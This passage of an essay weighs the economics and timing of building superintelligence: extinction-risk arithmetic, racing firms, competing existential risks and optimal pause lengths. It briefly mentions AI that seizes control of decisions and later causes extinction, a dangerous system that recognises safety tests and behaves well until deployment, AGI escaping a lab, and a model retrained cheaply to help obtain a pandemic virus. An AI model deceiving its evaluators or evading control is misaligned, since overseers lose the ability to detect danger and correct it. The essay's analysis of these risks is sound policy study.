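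Smaller budgets are much easier to justify. In his slides, Jones suggests $100 billion, or about a third of 1 percent of American GDP. At $10 million per life, this is worth spending if it prevents at least 10,000 deaths on average. In a population of 340 million, that means lowering the risk by about 0.003 percentage points. The first $100 billion could plausibly achieve that even if the next trillion did little, because researchers can start with the most promising projects.

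### Lasting danger and competing firms

Jones assumes that the planner knows the exact risk, but a small error in that figure can change the decision completely. With logarithmic utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 percent and never switches it on if the risk is 2 percent. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which Houlden adds in an extension called *‘The AI Dilemma’*. Another omission is the possibility that growth would help protect humanity from other dangers.

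Another assumption is that the danger ends when the planner stops the AI or survives the launch. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that takes control of important decisions and causes extinction later. It might have good goals at first but fail to correct them when its actions turn out to have harmful side effects. They illustrate this by giving even odds to each of four events: that AI able to replace all human labour arrives, that it takes control, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that, if they are not, it is unable to correct them later. The chance of catastrophe is then

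0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 19 percent,

and a third of this comes from AI whose goals were good when it took control. The odds are only illustrative, but a continuing danger would greatly change Jones's results. With γ at 2, a successful launch that halved the death rate but left a 0.5 percent yearly risk of extinction would not improve anyone's chance of staying alive. The highest risk worth taking at launch would fall from 29 percent back to 4.9 percent.

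Growiec and Prettner also argue that explosive growth requires AI to take over high-level decisions, because people making those decisions would slow growth down. If so, people could not both keep control and have the largest economic gains. They find that a planner whose utility has a ceiling may prefer not to develop such AI at all if the risk of extinction cannot be reduced to zero.

Real AI companies also have rivals, and no planner decides for all of them. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each decide when to stop developing a technology. Further development by the leading firm adds to the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm gains from continuing as long as the percentage increase in its profits exceeds the added chance of disaster. It would therefore accept a yearly risk of almost 10 percent for 10 percent growth in profits,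 while Jones's average American would accept at most 1.7 percent for the same growth in consumption. So firms that care only about profits may take far too much risk even if they cooperate perfectly.

Competition can make this worse. If each firm knows the other is rational and can see immediately when it stops, both stop by the point where neither would gain from continuing alone. If detection is slow, a firm that stops may fall behind before its rival responds, so both may continue until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm thinks the other is too likely to never stop. Faster detection usually helps, but Fudenberg and Koh find that it can also tempt each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

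Sharing the danger is not enough to prevent a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms all the competitors equally, yet raising its probability does not stop them from racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms that risk disaster whenever AI capabilities get ahead of safety. Even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, both may race at full speed because each expects the other to do so. They could instead settle into pausing whenever capabilities get slightly ahead of safety, which would be easier to sustain if they took account of the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

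## What would humanity face if it did not build superintelligence?

Jones's models include no extinction risk except AI. But a world that decided against superintelligence would still have nuclear weapons, and its biologists would still be learning to redesign viruses. On the impersonal view, the choice depends largely on how great these other dangers are and whether superintelligence would reduce them.

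### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. For example, every year that countries keep nuclear missiles ready to fire brings another chance of nuclear war. A transition risk arises once, during the change to a new situation, and the usual example is the launch of superintelligence.

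If the yearly chance of catastrophe stays at *h*, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*ht*). A risk of 0.1 percent a year amounts to about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. People can reduce a state risk by leaving the dangerous situation sooner, and a transition risk by preparing for longer. These two approaches conflict if superintelligence is the way out, because each year of preparation is another year of exposure.

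Some dangers are of both kinds. Discovering how to make a virus that could kill everyone would be a transition, and living in a world where thousands of people know the method would be a state.

### How large are the other dangers?

Nobody can measure how often humanity goes extinct, so estimates of the risk rest on judgement. The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord reviewed the science of each danger and then gave his own estimate of its probability over the next hundred years, warning that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 80 experts to exchange arguments for several months before giving their final forecasts. The table shows Ord's figures and the median forecasts of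 the two groups.

| Cause | Ord, next 100 years | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Experts, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| All causes | 17% | 1% | 6% |

Ord counts permanent collapse and permanent tyranny as well as extinction, so his figures should be somewhat higher than the superforecasters', but this hardly explains why his figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times theirs. Opinions about which danger is greatest have also changed without a catastrophe prompting them to. In an informal survey at an Oxford conference in 2008, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that weapons made with molecular nanotechnology would end humanity by 2100, and a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would. Ord's list, published twelve years later, has no separate entry for nanotechnology.

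Higher estimates of total existential risk are less useful here. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent, but his figure includes AI and he did not divide it by cause, so we can't tell from it how much risk would remain without superintelligence.

Suppose a launch has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction but would end every other existential risk if it succeeded. Ord's figures for everything except AI combine to about 9 percent per century. If that danger stayed constant, the total risk from never launching would reach 10 percent after 115 years, and over any longer period launching would have been safer. The superforecasters' figures leave roughly 0.6 percent for causes other than AI, and the same calculation then gives about 1,300 years. A permanent ban therefore looks much worse on Ord's estimates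 than on theirs, although waiting for a safer launch might be better than either launching now or never launching.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk* offers the simpler rule that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks combined. Ord's estimates of AI risk and of the other risks combined are nearly equal, as are the experts', so the rule gives little guidance on whether to delay. It also doesn't account for how much safer each year of delay would make the launch.

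All these figures are forecasts for the actual world, in which somebody may well build superintelligence this century. A world that did not build it would be exposed to the other dangers for longer, but terrorists would have less capable AI to help them. Bostrom expects the danger from other technologies to grow, though it could shrink if governments prepared for it.

One argument suggests that dangers other than AI are worse than they look. In 2014 Bostrom judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk of AI, and concluded that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad on the impersonal view. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of discussion notes on his book, reports an objection from a reader, Kenzi Amodei. There are about 10²² stars within sight, yet we see no sign of any civilization that has spread among them, so something must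 stop nearly all civilizations before they spread. A runaway AI that spread through space would be as visible as a civilization that did, so whatever stops civilizations is probably something other than AI, and may well come before it.

This is weak evidence. The obstacle may be behind us, since the origin of life or of complex cells could be extraordinarily unlikely. An AI might also kill its makers and then not spread into space. And none of the known dangers looks deadly enough to destroy almost every civilization that faces it.

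### Would an aligned superintelligence make people safer?

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared our goals could advise governments on the consequences of large decisions, help them avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. His earlier paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) lists weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely among the technologies that such a system would probably develop. These weapons would end the danger of nuclear war, but they would also give whoever controlled the system power over every other country.

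The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that even aligned superintelligence would make the world more dangerous. He thinks people cannot understand nature deeply enough to benefit without also learning how to do great harm. Quantum mechanics, for instance, helped produce both modern medicine and nuclear weapons. Superintelligence would speed up such discoveries and reduce the skill and money a person needs to use them. Nielsen fears somebody would find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill nearly everyone. One candidate is mirror bacteria, artificial organisms that would be built from mirror images of the usual molecules and that our immune systems might fail to recognise.

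Nielsen argues that an aligned system's refusal to help a murderer protects people only if every powerful system would also refuse. Armies will want systems without such limits, and other people will remove the limits. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available model, which made it much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Some people would use such help. The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 members, wanted to bring about the end of the world. According to one historian, police found enough of the cult's nerve gas to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed only dozens. A similar group with expert help could be far more dangerous.

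Nielsen's argument is strongest if many people have their own superintelligence. His colleague Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that a single system might instead take control of the world, in which case its goals would matter more than anything else. That system could stop anyone from making a plague. But if its goals were even slightly wrong, or if it served only a few people, it could create a permanent tyranny.

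A middle possibility is that many groups have superintelligence and most use it for defence. They could design vaccines quickly and check every order for synthetic DNA. Nielsen agrees that people usually manage new dangers by responding to problems as they arise, but sees no reason defence should always be able to keep up. His example is fire, which costs nothing to start. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fires.

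Nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists, so it is hard to say who is right. But Nielsen's argument is a good reason not to assume that a successful launch would end all other existential risks. If it did, then on Ord's figures a launch with a 10 percent risk would take about 115 years to improve the chance of survival. If superintelligence only halved the other risks, it would take about 230 years. If it increased them, the launch would never improve the chance of survival.

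People may not be safe even without superintelligence. Nielsen says he worries about scientific ingenuity in general. Human scientists might find the same dangerous technologies, perhaps centuries later, and the benefit of not building superintelligence would then be more time to prepare for them.

### Which technology should come first?

In 2002 Bostrom proposed a policy he called differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In biology, this means speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and holding back research on weapons. He thought people probably could not prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how quickly technologies arrive and in what order.

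Bostrom also applied the idea to superintelligence in 2002 and 2003, giving a more general version of Yudkowsky's earlier argument for building AI before nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can protect people from nanotechnology, so they face only one serious danger.

The same reasoning applies to advanced biotechnology. Let *s* be the risk from launching superintelligence and *b* the risk from advanced biotechnology in a world without superintelligence. The chance of survival is 1 − *s* if superintelligence comes first and removes the biological danger, and (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*) if biotechnology comes first. Survival is therefore more likely if superintelligence comes first, for any *b* and *s* strictly between 0 and 1.

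But this assumes that the launch is equally dangerous whenever it happens. If people used the extra time to lower its risk to *s*′, biotechnology first would be better when

(1 − *b*)(1 − *s*′) > 1 − *s*.

With *s* at 10 percent and *b* at Ord's 3.3 percent, launching later is better if the risk from AI has fallen below 6.9 percent by then. With the superforecasters' figure for *b*, a fall of 0.02 percentage points is enough. The order therefore matters less than whether people can use the time to make AI safer.

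Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using genetic engineering to produce a team of extremely intelligent people who could guide humanity through the transition to superintelligence. Nielsen is wary of such plans because cleverer people would also be better at finding dangerous technologies. Bostrom had less hope for nanotechnology, which he thought would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by making it easier to copy human minds into computers.

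Nobody can speed up superintelligence without speeding up biology too. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's summary of a strategy he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that AI could enable rogue actors to engineer biological weapons. AI may become able to do that before it can protect anyone from those weapons. Suppose that such weapons would otherwise arrive in 2040 and superintelligence in 2050. If faster AI research brings the weapons forward to 2030 but superintelligence only to 2045, the dangerous period between them grows from ten years to fifteen.

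Choosing between particular projects is more practical than choosing between AI and biotechnology as a whole. A government can pay for sensors that detect new diseases without paying for more capable AI. But research meant to be harmless can reveal something dangerous. Nielsen mentions scientists who accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice.

### Would faster growth make people safer?

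Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that concern for humanity's long-term survival should usually lead people to speed up technological development in general. Their two reasons, summarised in *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, are that faster progress means less time at each dangerous stage and that richer societies will pay more for safety. Existential risk would therefore rise at first, as people invent dangerous technologies, and then fall as they become rich enough to care more about survival than about further growth.

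Jones's utility function shows how the second reason works. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 6 times yearly consumption to the average American today, 13 times if Americans become twice as rich, and 69 times if they become ten times as rich. People would therefore give up 0.6 percent of their consumption now to remove a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, 1.3 percent at twice the income, and 6.9 percent at ten times. With logarithmic utility, the share rises only to 0.8 percent at ten times the income, so this part of the argument depends on extra money losing its value quickly as people get richer.

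Safety spending also has to work. If each new generation of technology doubles the danger and the extra spending removes only a third of it, the danger keeps growing however rich people become. Someone must also be willing to pay for safety. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so if their government considers only its own citizens, it will ignore 96 percent of the lives its spending might save. Growth may also give more people access to dangerous equipment before it makes governments cautious.

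Whether the first reason holds depends on the kind of risk. *AI acceleration* gives the example of developing AI safely in ten steps, and concludes that taking them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure to danger. That is right for a state risk. At 0.5 percent a year, the total risk falls from about 10 percent to 2.5 percent. But if each step carries a 1 percent risk, the total is about 10 percent at either speed. If hurrying raises the risk of each step to 2 percent, the total rises to about 18 percent.

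Most of the danger in building superintelligence seems to come from the steps themselves, so Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument supports faster growth in general much better than it supports a faster launch of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner has warned elsewhere that international competition could make people race through an intelligence explosion, and that this would be extremely dangerous.

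### How much could narrower AI deliver?

People who reject superintelligence do not have to give up AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants people to refuse to build systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent, and to build tools that lack at least one of these qualities. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist but cannot do anything else. Aguirre proposes limits of 10²⁷ computing operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. His training limit is a thousand times higher than the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty.

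Narrower AI might provide most of the economic benefit of superintelligence. Under Jones's utility function with γ set to 2, doubling everyone's consumption gives the average American half the utility that unlimited wealth could add, and multiplying it by ten gives 90 percent. AI tools and ordinary growth could plausibly double incomes within a generation.

In Bostrom's simplest model, better ordinary medicine weakens the case for gambling on superintelligence mainly for people who discount the future. Suppose AI tools help doctors raise the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 60 without superintelligence. The highest risk worth taking for 1,400 years of life then falls only from 97 to 96 percent. If people discount the future at 3 percent a year, it falls from 44 to 34 percent. For everyone else, the case depends on whether researchers can stop ageing without superintelligence.

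Tools could also help with other existential risks, for instance by spotting a new virus early. They would do less to prevent wars, which depend on what governments want.

*Existential Risks* counts a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never realise most of its potential. If that potential requires superintelligence, never building it would be a catastrophe by this definition, even if everyone lived comfortably for a billion years. Many people would find that a strange use of the word "catastrophe". Someone who accepts the definition can still support a limit on AI that later generations may lift.

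The more common objection is that nobody could maintain the limit. Nielsen, who favours slowing down, points out that personal assistants, trading systems and military robots work better when they can act on their own, so companies have a strong reason to add autonomy to a tool. Hendrycks says that voluntary pauses by companies cannot stop governments from racing for military advantage. The strategy he wrote with Schmidt and Wang, quoted in *Superintelligence Strategy a Pragmatic Path to Doom*, calls a moratorium on AI development "aspirational, but not a viable plan".

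They expect governments to deter one another instead, by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one country control over the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy a Pragmatic Path to Doom* objects that cyberattacks and strikes on power plants sound more like a hot war than a strategy for avoiding one. The deterrence proposal also weakens its proponents' case against a moratorium, because governments that can find and sabotage a rival's superintelligence project have some of what they need to enforce an agreed limit.

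A limit could also be too loose. FAI's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) warns that even AI no better than human experts could make states collapse, because people could put billions of copies to work and change the economy faster than governments could respond. This is a reason to stop before AGI, as Aguirre proposes, but the economic temptation to continue would be greatest at AGI.

Any limit would face a state risk, since a government might break it in any year. If that chance were 2 percent a year, the limit would have about an even chance of lasting 35 years. That may be long enough for AI tools to transform medicine and for researchers to learn much more about alignment, but no one could count on never facing a launch of superintelligence.

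## When does waiting for more safety cost more than it gains?

Superintelligence that is too dangerous to launch today may be worth launching in ten years, when researchers have had time to make it safer. But people will die of other causes during those ten years, and a war or a plague could end humanity. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if that year's safety work prevents more expected harm than the delay allows. How long to wait depends on whether we count the deaths of living people or only the end of humanity, and on how quickly safety work reduces the risk.

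### A rule for when to launch

As before, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are a person's yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch. Let *P* be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and suppose safety work steadily lowers *P* at a rate *s* per year. If people launch now, they live for another (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years on average. Waiting one more year affects that average as follows.

- People live through the year, which adds 1.
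- Safety work lowers *P* by about *sP*, which adds *sP*/*m*₁.
- A fraction *m*₀ of people die before the launch, which subtracts *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁.

Waiting is better if the first two amounts together exceed the last. Multiplying everything by *m*₁ and collecting the terms in *P* gives

*P* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*).

Bostrom reaches the same rule by calculus in an appendix. With his figures of 1/40 for *m*₀ and 1/1,400 for *m*₁, and with *s* at 10 percent, people should wait while the risk is above 19 percent. If a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, it takes

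ln(0.5/0.194)/0.1 ≈ 9.5 years

to bring the risk down to that level. At 50 percent, another year of work lowers the risk by about five percentage points, and it costs each person only a 2.5 percent chance of missing a launch that is as likely to kill her as to save her. At 10 percent, another year lowers the risk by one point and costs more than two.

Similar arithmetic shows when to launch if all that matters is whether humanity survives. If the background chance of extinction is *h* per year, a year's wait adds *sP* to the chance of survival and subtracts *h*(1 − *P*), so waiting is better while

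*P* > *h*/(*h* + *s*).

If *h* is 0.1 percent, close to Ord's estimate for dangers other than AI, people should wait to build superintelligence until its risk falls to 1 percent. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the wait is about 39 years. With the superforecasters' lower estimate of the other dangers, it is about 64 years.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Humanity's chance of survival | Average years left for people now alive |
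|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 700 |
| After 9.5 years | 19% | 80% | 900 |
| After 39 years | 1% | 95% | 545 |

Waiting the extra thirty years raises humanity's chance of survival by 15 percentage points, but people now alive lose about 350 years of life each. A 39-year wait is worse for them than launching immediately, because on these figures more than 60 percent of them would die before the launch.

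Yet the two rules are almost the same, except that one uses a person's yearly chance of death (2.5 percent) and the other uses humanity's yearly chance of extinction (0.1 percent). Someone who thought humanity's risk was also 2.5 percent a year would want to launch at about the same time under either rule.

Damon Binder proposed the survival rule in 2021. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. When the risk from launching is 1 percent, another year of work raises the chance of success by about a tenth of a percent, and the background hazard lowers it by the same amount. The rule also shows why a threatened government may launch too early for everyone else. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of its own destruction will accept a 9 percent risk from launching, while humanity as a whole should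 wait until that risk falls to 1 percent.

Even for people now alive, a wait of 9.5 years is probably too short. That figure assumes a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which would mean 200 million deaths annually among eight billion people. The actual number is about 62 million. Bostrom gets 2.5 percent by assuming that someone with 40 years left has the same risk of dying every year, but most people die near the end of that time. At the current death rate of about 0.8 percent, the highest risk worth taking is 7 percent and the wait is 20 years. The right wait is between 9.5 and 20 years, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The same correction would lengthen most of the waits Bostrom calculates.

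People of different ages should also want different launch dates. By the first rule, someone with ten years left should want to launch almost immediately at a risk of 50 percent, and someone with sixty years left should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom adds that sick, poor and miserable people have less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch.

### Fast progress, slow progress and impatience

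The table gives some of the waits that Bostrom calculates for people who count every future year equally.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
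| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

In the model, an early launch is best when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If researchers can remove 90 percent of the risk in a year, a short wait is enough. If they can remove only 1 percent, waiting gains so little that people may as well take the risk while they are alive to benefit. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the longest optimal wait is just under ten years, when the risk falls by about 8 percent a year. If it falls by less than about 2.4 percent a year, launching at once is best.

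So on Bostrom's assumptions, living people should support a thirty-year ban only if they think both that a launch today would almost certainly kill them and that safety work will go very slowly, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

Discounting the future lengthens the wait, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less. At a discount rate of 3 percent, someone who starts from a 50 percent risk should wait 11.3 years instead of 9.4 if safety improves by 10 percent a year. If it improves by 1 percent a year, the wait goes from zero to 29 years. At 0.1 percent a year, the wait becomes 142 years, and at the model's death rate all but about 3 percent of the people now alive would die before the launch.

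If a successful launch also makes life twice as good, the 11.3-year wait falls to 6.7 years and the 29-year wait falls to zero. Impatience can then shorten the wait, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 3 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 11.3 years if life only gets longer, but shortens it from 7.7 to 6.7 years if life also gets twice as good.

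There is a limit to how much a bigger prize can justify. Someone who could look forward to an infinitely good life would still want to reach it, and waiting improves her chances as long as safety advances faster than she is likely to die. Bostrom's formula for this case puts the highest risk worth taking at once at

(*m*₀ + ρ)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *s*),

where ρ is the discount rate. With ρ at 3 percent and risk falling by 10 percent a year, the limit is 34 percent. Starting from 50 percent, even an infinite prize would justify waiting about three and a half years.

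None of these launch dates is safe in the ordinary sense. One version of the model assumes that life becomes twice as good, people discount at 3 percent and extra years gradually lose value. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety improves by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the launch then has a 21 percent chance of killing everyone. The risk at launch is nearly the same if it starts at 99 percent, because the best wait is longer. If safety improves by 50 percent a year, the risk at launch is about 4 percent.

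### Pausing once AGI exists

The discussion so far has assumed that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after someone has built AGI but before anyone deploys it widely. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how AGI will be designed. Afterwards they can study the AGI itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research.

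He therefore assumes that the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year until AGI is available, and then in four stages:

- at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years,
- at 25 percent a year for the next year,
- at 5 or 10 percent a year for five years after that,
- at 2 percent a year from then on.

The first 1.3 years cut the risk almost in half. At the slower of the two rates, the next five years remove only about 23 percent of the remaining risk. The table shows how long people should then pause before deploying AGI if safety improves by 5 percent a year both before AGI and during the five-year stage. The starting risk is the risk of launching AGI today.

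| Years until AGI is available | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | No pause | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The same few pause lengths recur because each pause ends when Bostrom's assumed rate of progress drops. A pause of 3.6 months ends with the burst of very fast progress, one of 1.3 years with the fast year after it, and one of 6.3 years with the five-year stage. If the burst lasted two years, many of the recommended pauses would be longer. The model gives a good reason to pause while progress is unusually fast, but it doesn't predict how many months that will last.

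If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, Bostrom finds that they should often hurry to build it and then pause before launching it, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would normally take five years, with safety improving by 5 percent a year, and a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk. The best plan is then to build AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years.

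This result assumes that the burst of progress would be just as large if AGI arrived five years early. But researchers may need those years to develop the tools they would use on the real system. Without that preparation, they might spend the 3.6 months working out what to test.

The model also assumes that AGI is harmless until someone deploys it, although it could be stolen or escape from the laboratory. Suppose AGI carries a 20 percent risk when it first becomes available. Under the simple rule without discounting, the first 3.6 months of the pause are worthwhile unless the undeployed system has more than about a 17 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The slower year that follows is worth starting only if that chance is below about 2 percent. A long pause therefore requires much more confidence in the laboratory's security than a short one.

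Finally, people can decide how long to pause as they go. In another model, they do not know how dangerous the AGI is, so they start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. They test the AGI each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 percent, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk.

A simpler example shows how such a test helps. Suppose a system's risk is equally likely to be 5 or 80 percent, an average of 42.5 percent. A system with a 5 percent risk passes the test 95 percent of the time, and one with an 80 percent risk passes 20 percent of the time. The average risk falls to 18 percent after one pass and rises to 76 percent after one failure. If the two possible risks were 10 and 20 percent instead, a single pass would hardly help distinguish them.

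In Bostrom's results, tests can delay a launch or bring it forward. If AGI is five years away and safety improves by 10 percent a year until then, tests extend the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. The pause averages less than five months for a system that would have carried a 1 percent risk at the outset, and 5.6 years for one that would have carried a 99 percent risk. If AGI is available now, with safety improving by 10 percent a year in the five-year stage, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the average risk, because people can launch earlier when the results are good.

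This is a better policy than choosing a date, but it works only if dangerous systems fail the tests. A dangerous system that recognised the tests and behaved well until deployment would pass, and the average risk in the simpler example would stay at 42.5 percent. Whoever runs the tests must also be willing to stop when a system fails.

### Delaying an economic boom

In Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model, the planner can wait for a safer AI. The AI raises economic growth from 2 to 30 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. A six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent.

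Houlden finds this pause worthwhile only if extra money keeps much of its value to people as they get rich. Even then, either the discount rate must be low or the pause must reduce risk by the larger amount. The gain can reach 3.3 percent of the value of the whole future, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4 percent.

These results look too unfavourable to pausing when Jones's γ is 2. Unlimited wealth could then raise the average American's utility by only a sixth, so getting it six months late is no worse than losing a month of life. Under Jones's stopping rule, the AI would run for about five years, at a total risk of about 5 percent. Cutting that risk by a tenth would give someone with 40 years left about ten more weeks of expected life, before any discounting.

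Houlden also lets the planner choose how long to pause. If the yearly risk falls by 10 percent for each year of pausing, a five-year pause lowers it from 1 to 0.6 percent and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. In the original results, not pausing was the best choice in many cases. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction: the code had found the best choice among nearby ones instead of the best overall, and with new code a pause is best for some settings. The old table is still in the article, but it isn't reliable evidence against pausing.

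### How quickly does safety improve?

All these answers depend on the rate of safety progress, which is the weakest input. Bostrom tried values from zero to 99 percent a year rather than measuring it, and he admits that some are perhaps unrealistic. The table applies the two simple rules to a starting risk of 50 percent and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

| Rate of safety progress | Highest risk worth taking for people now alive | Their wait | Highest risk worth taking for humanity's survival | Wait |
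|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 9% | 170 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.5 years | 1% | 39 years |
| 50% | 4.6% | 4.8 years | 0.2% | 11 years |

The two views disagree most when safety progress is slow. At 1 percent a year, people who care only about the living should launch now, while people who care only about humanity's survival should wait until about 2200. Knowing the rate of progress would matter more than settling many details of how people value their later years.

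Nobody can directly measure the risk of launching a superintelligence, because a launch that kills everyone can happen only once. Researchers can count how often present models lie or break rules, but halving those failures may not halve the chance of catastrophe. The remaining failures might be the dangerous ones, and a stronger model might fail in new ways.

Expert estimates do not settle the question either. If safety work had lowered the risk by a tenth each year since 2023, someone who put it at 20 percent then should have put it at about 15 percent in 2026. Checking this would require estimates from the same people, for the same kind of system, in both years. Bengio estimated 20 percent in 2023 and Irving estimated 50 percent in 2026, but they had different ideas of what might go wrong, so the higher figure does not show that safety got worse.

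OpenAI's pause in September 2026 suggests that its safeguards had fallen behind its newest models. But the rate in these calculations is how quickly a given system becomes safer to launch. Even if safety research is making last year's systems safer, the risk of the next launch can rise because each new system is more dangerous than the one before.

People who are unsure how quickly research lowers the risk should usually still wait, but for less time. Suppose research is equally likely to lower a 50 percent risk by 10 percent a year or to achieve nothing. By the rule for people now alive, they should wait about 5.5 years, instead of the 9.5 they should wait if they were sure of the 10 percent rate. If they could find out which was true after a year or two, they should act on that instead, so early evidence about the rate is valuable.

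We also don't know how much of the safety work on weaker systems will carry over to superintelligence. If research makes present systems 10 percent safer each year but only a quarter of that carries over, superintelligence becomes only 2.5 percent safer each year. The justified wait then falls from 9.5 years to about one if the aim is to benefit people now alive, but rises from 39 years to more than a hundred if the aim is humanity's survival.

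Bostrom and the proponents of a ban agree that weaker systems may teach researchers too little about AGI. Bostrom concludes that researchers should reach AGI soon and study it directly. Scher and colleagues think nobody should build it yet, because they doubt that humanity could recover from a mistake with it. Bostrom's late pause is a good plan if there is a stage at which a system is strong enough to show the important problems but still weak enough to control. If dangerous abilities arrive together with the first signs of trouble, researchers would have to learn what they can from theory and weaker systems, however slowly.

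### When a pause does harm

A pause can also make the eventual launch more dangerous. Bostrom warns that if companies stop training AI while chips and algorithms keep improving, AI may leap ahead when the pause ends, giving people no chance to get used to the systems in between. If safety research removes 10 percent of the risk each year but these accumulated improvements add 8 percent, risk falls by only about 2 percent a year. At that rate, people now alive gain nothing by waiting if the risk they face is 50 percent. This objection is strong against a pause that covers only large training runs, but weaker against the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which also limits chips and research on better training methods.

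Less careful developers may use a pause to catch up. Suppose the leading company could lower its risk of causing an existential catastrophe from 20 to 15 percent by pausing, but a rival that overtook it would launch with a 40 percent risk. Even if the delay itself did no harm, the pause would be worthwhile only if the chance of being overtaken were below 20 percent. Bostrom adds that a moratorium with a national security exemption could move the work into military programmes, where outsiders would see less of it and the staff might be worse at making AI safe.

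A pause also wastes time if nobody uses it for safety work. Houlden says that pausing alone is unlikely to make AI safer and that it should come with investment in safety research. Badly written rules could slow that research by burdening researchers with paperwork or denying them access to the best models. A pause that comes too early may also make people less willing to accept another. If only one year-long pause is possible, it should come when a year of work would help most, which in Bostrom's model is just after AGI becomes available. Saving the pause until then makes sense only if researchers will be able to study AGI safely.

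Another danger is that a temporary pause becomes permanent. In the first example, launching now at a risk of 50 percent gives people alive today 700 years on average, waiting 9.5 years gives them 900, and never launching gives them 40. Waiting therefore gives them more years on average if the chance that the pause never ends is below about 23 percent. Someone who thinks the world is better off without superintelligence will not count a permanent pause as a danger.

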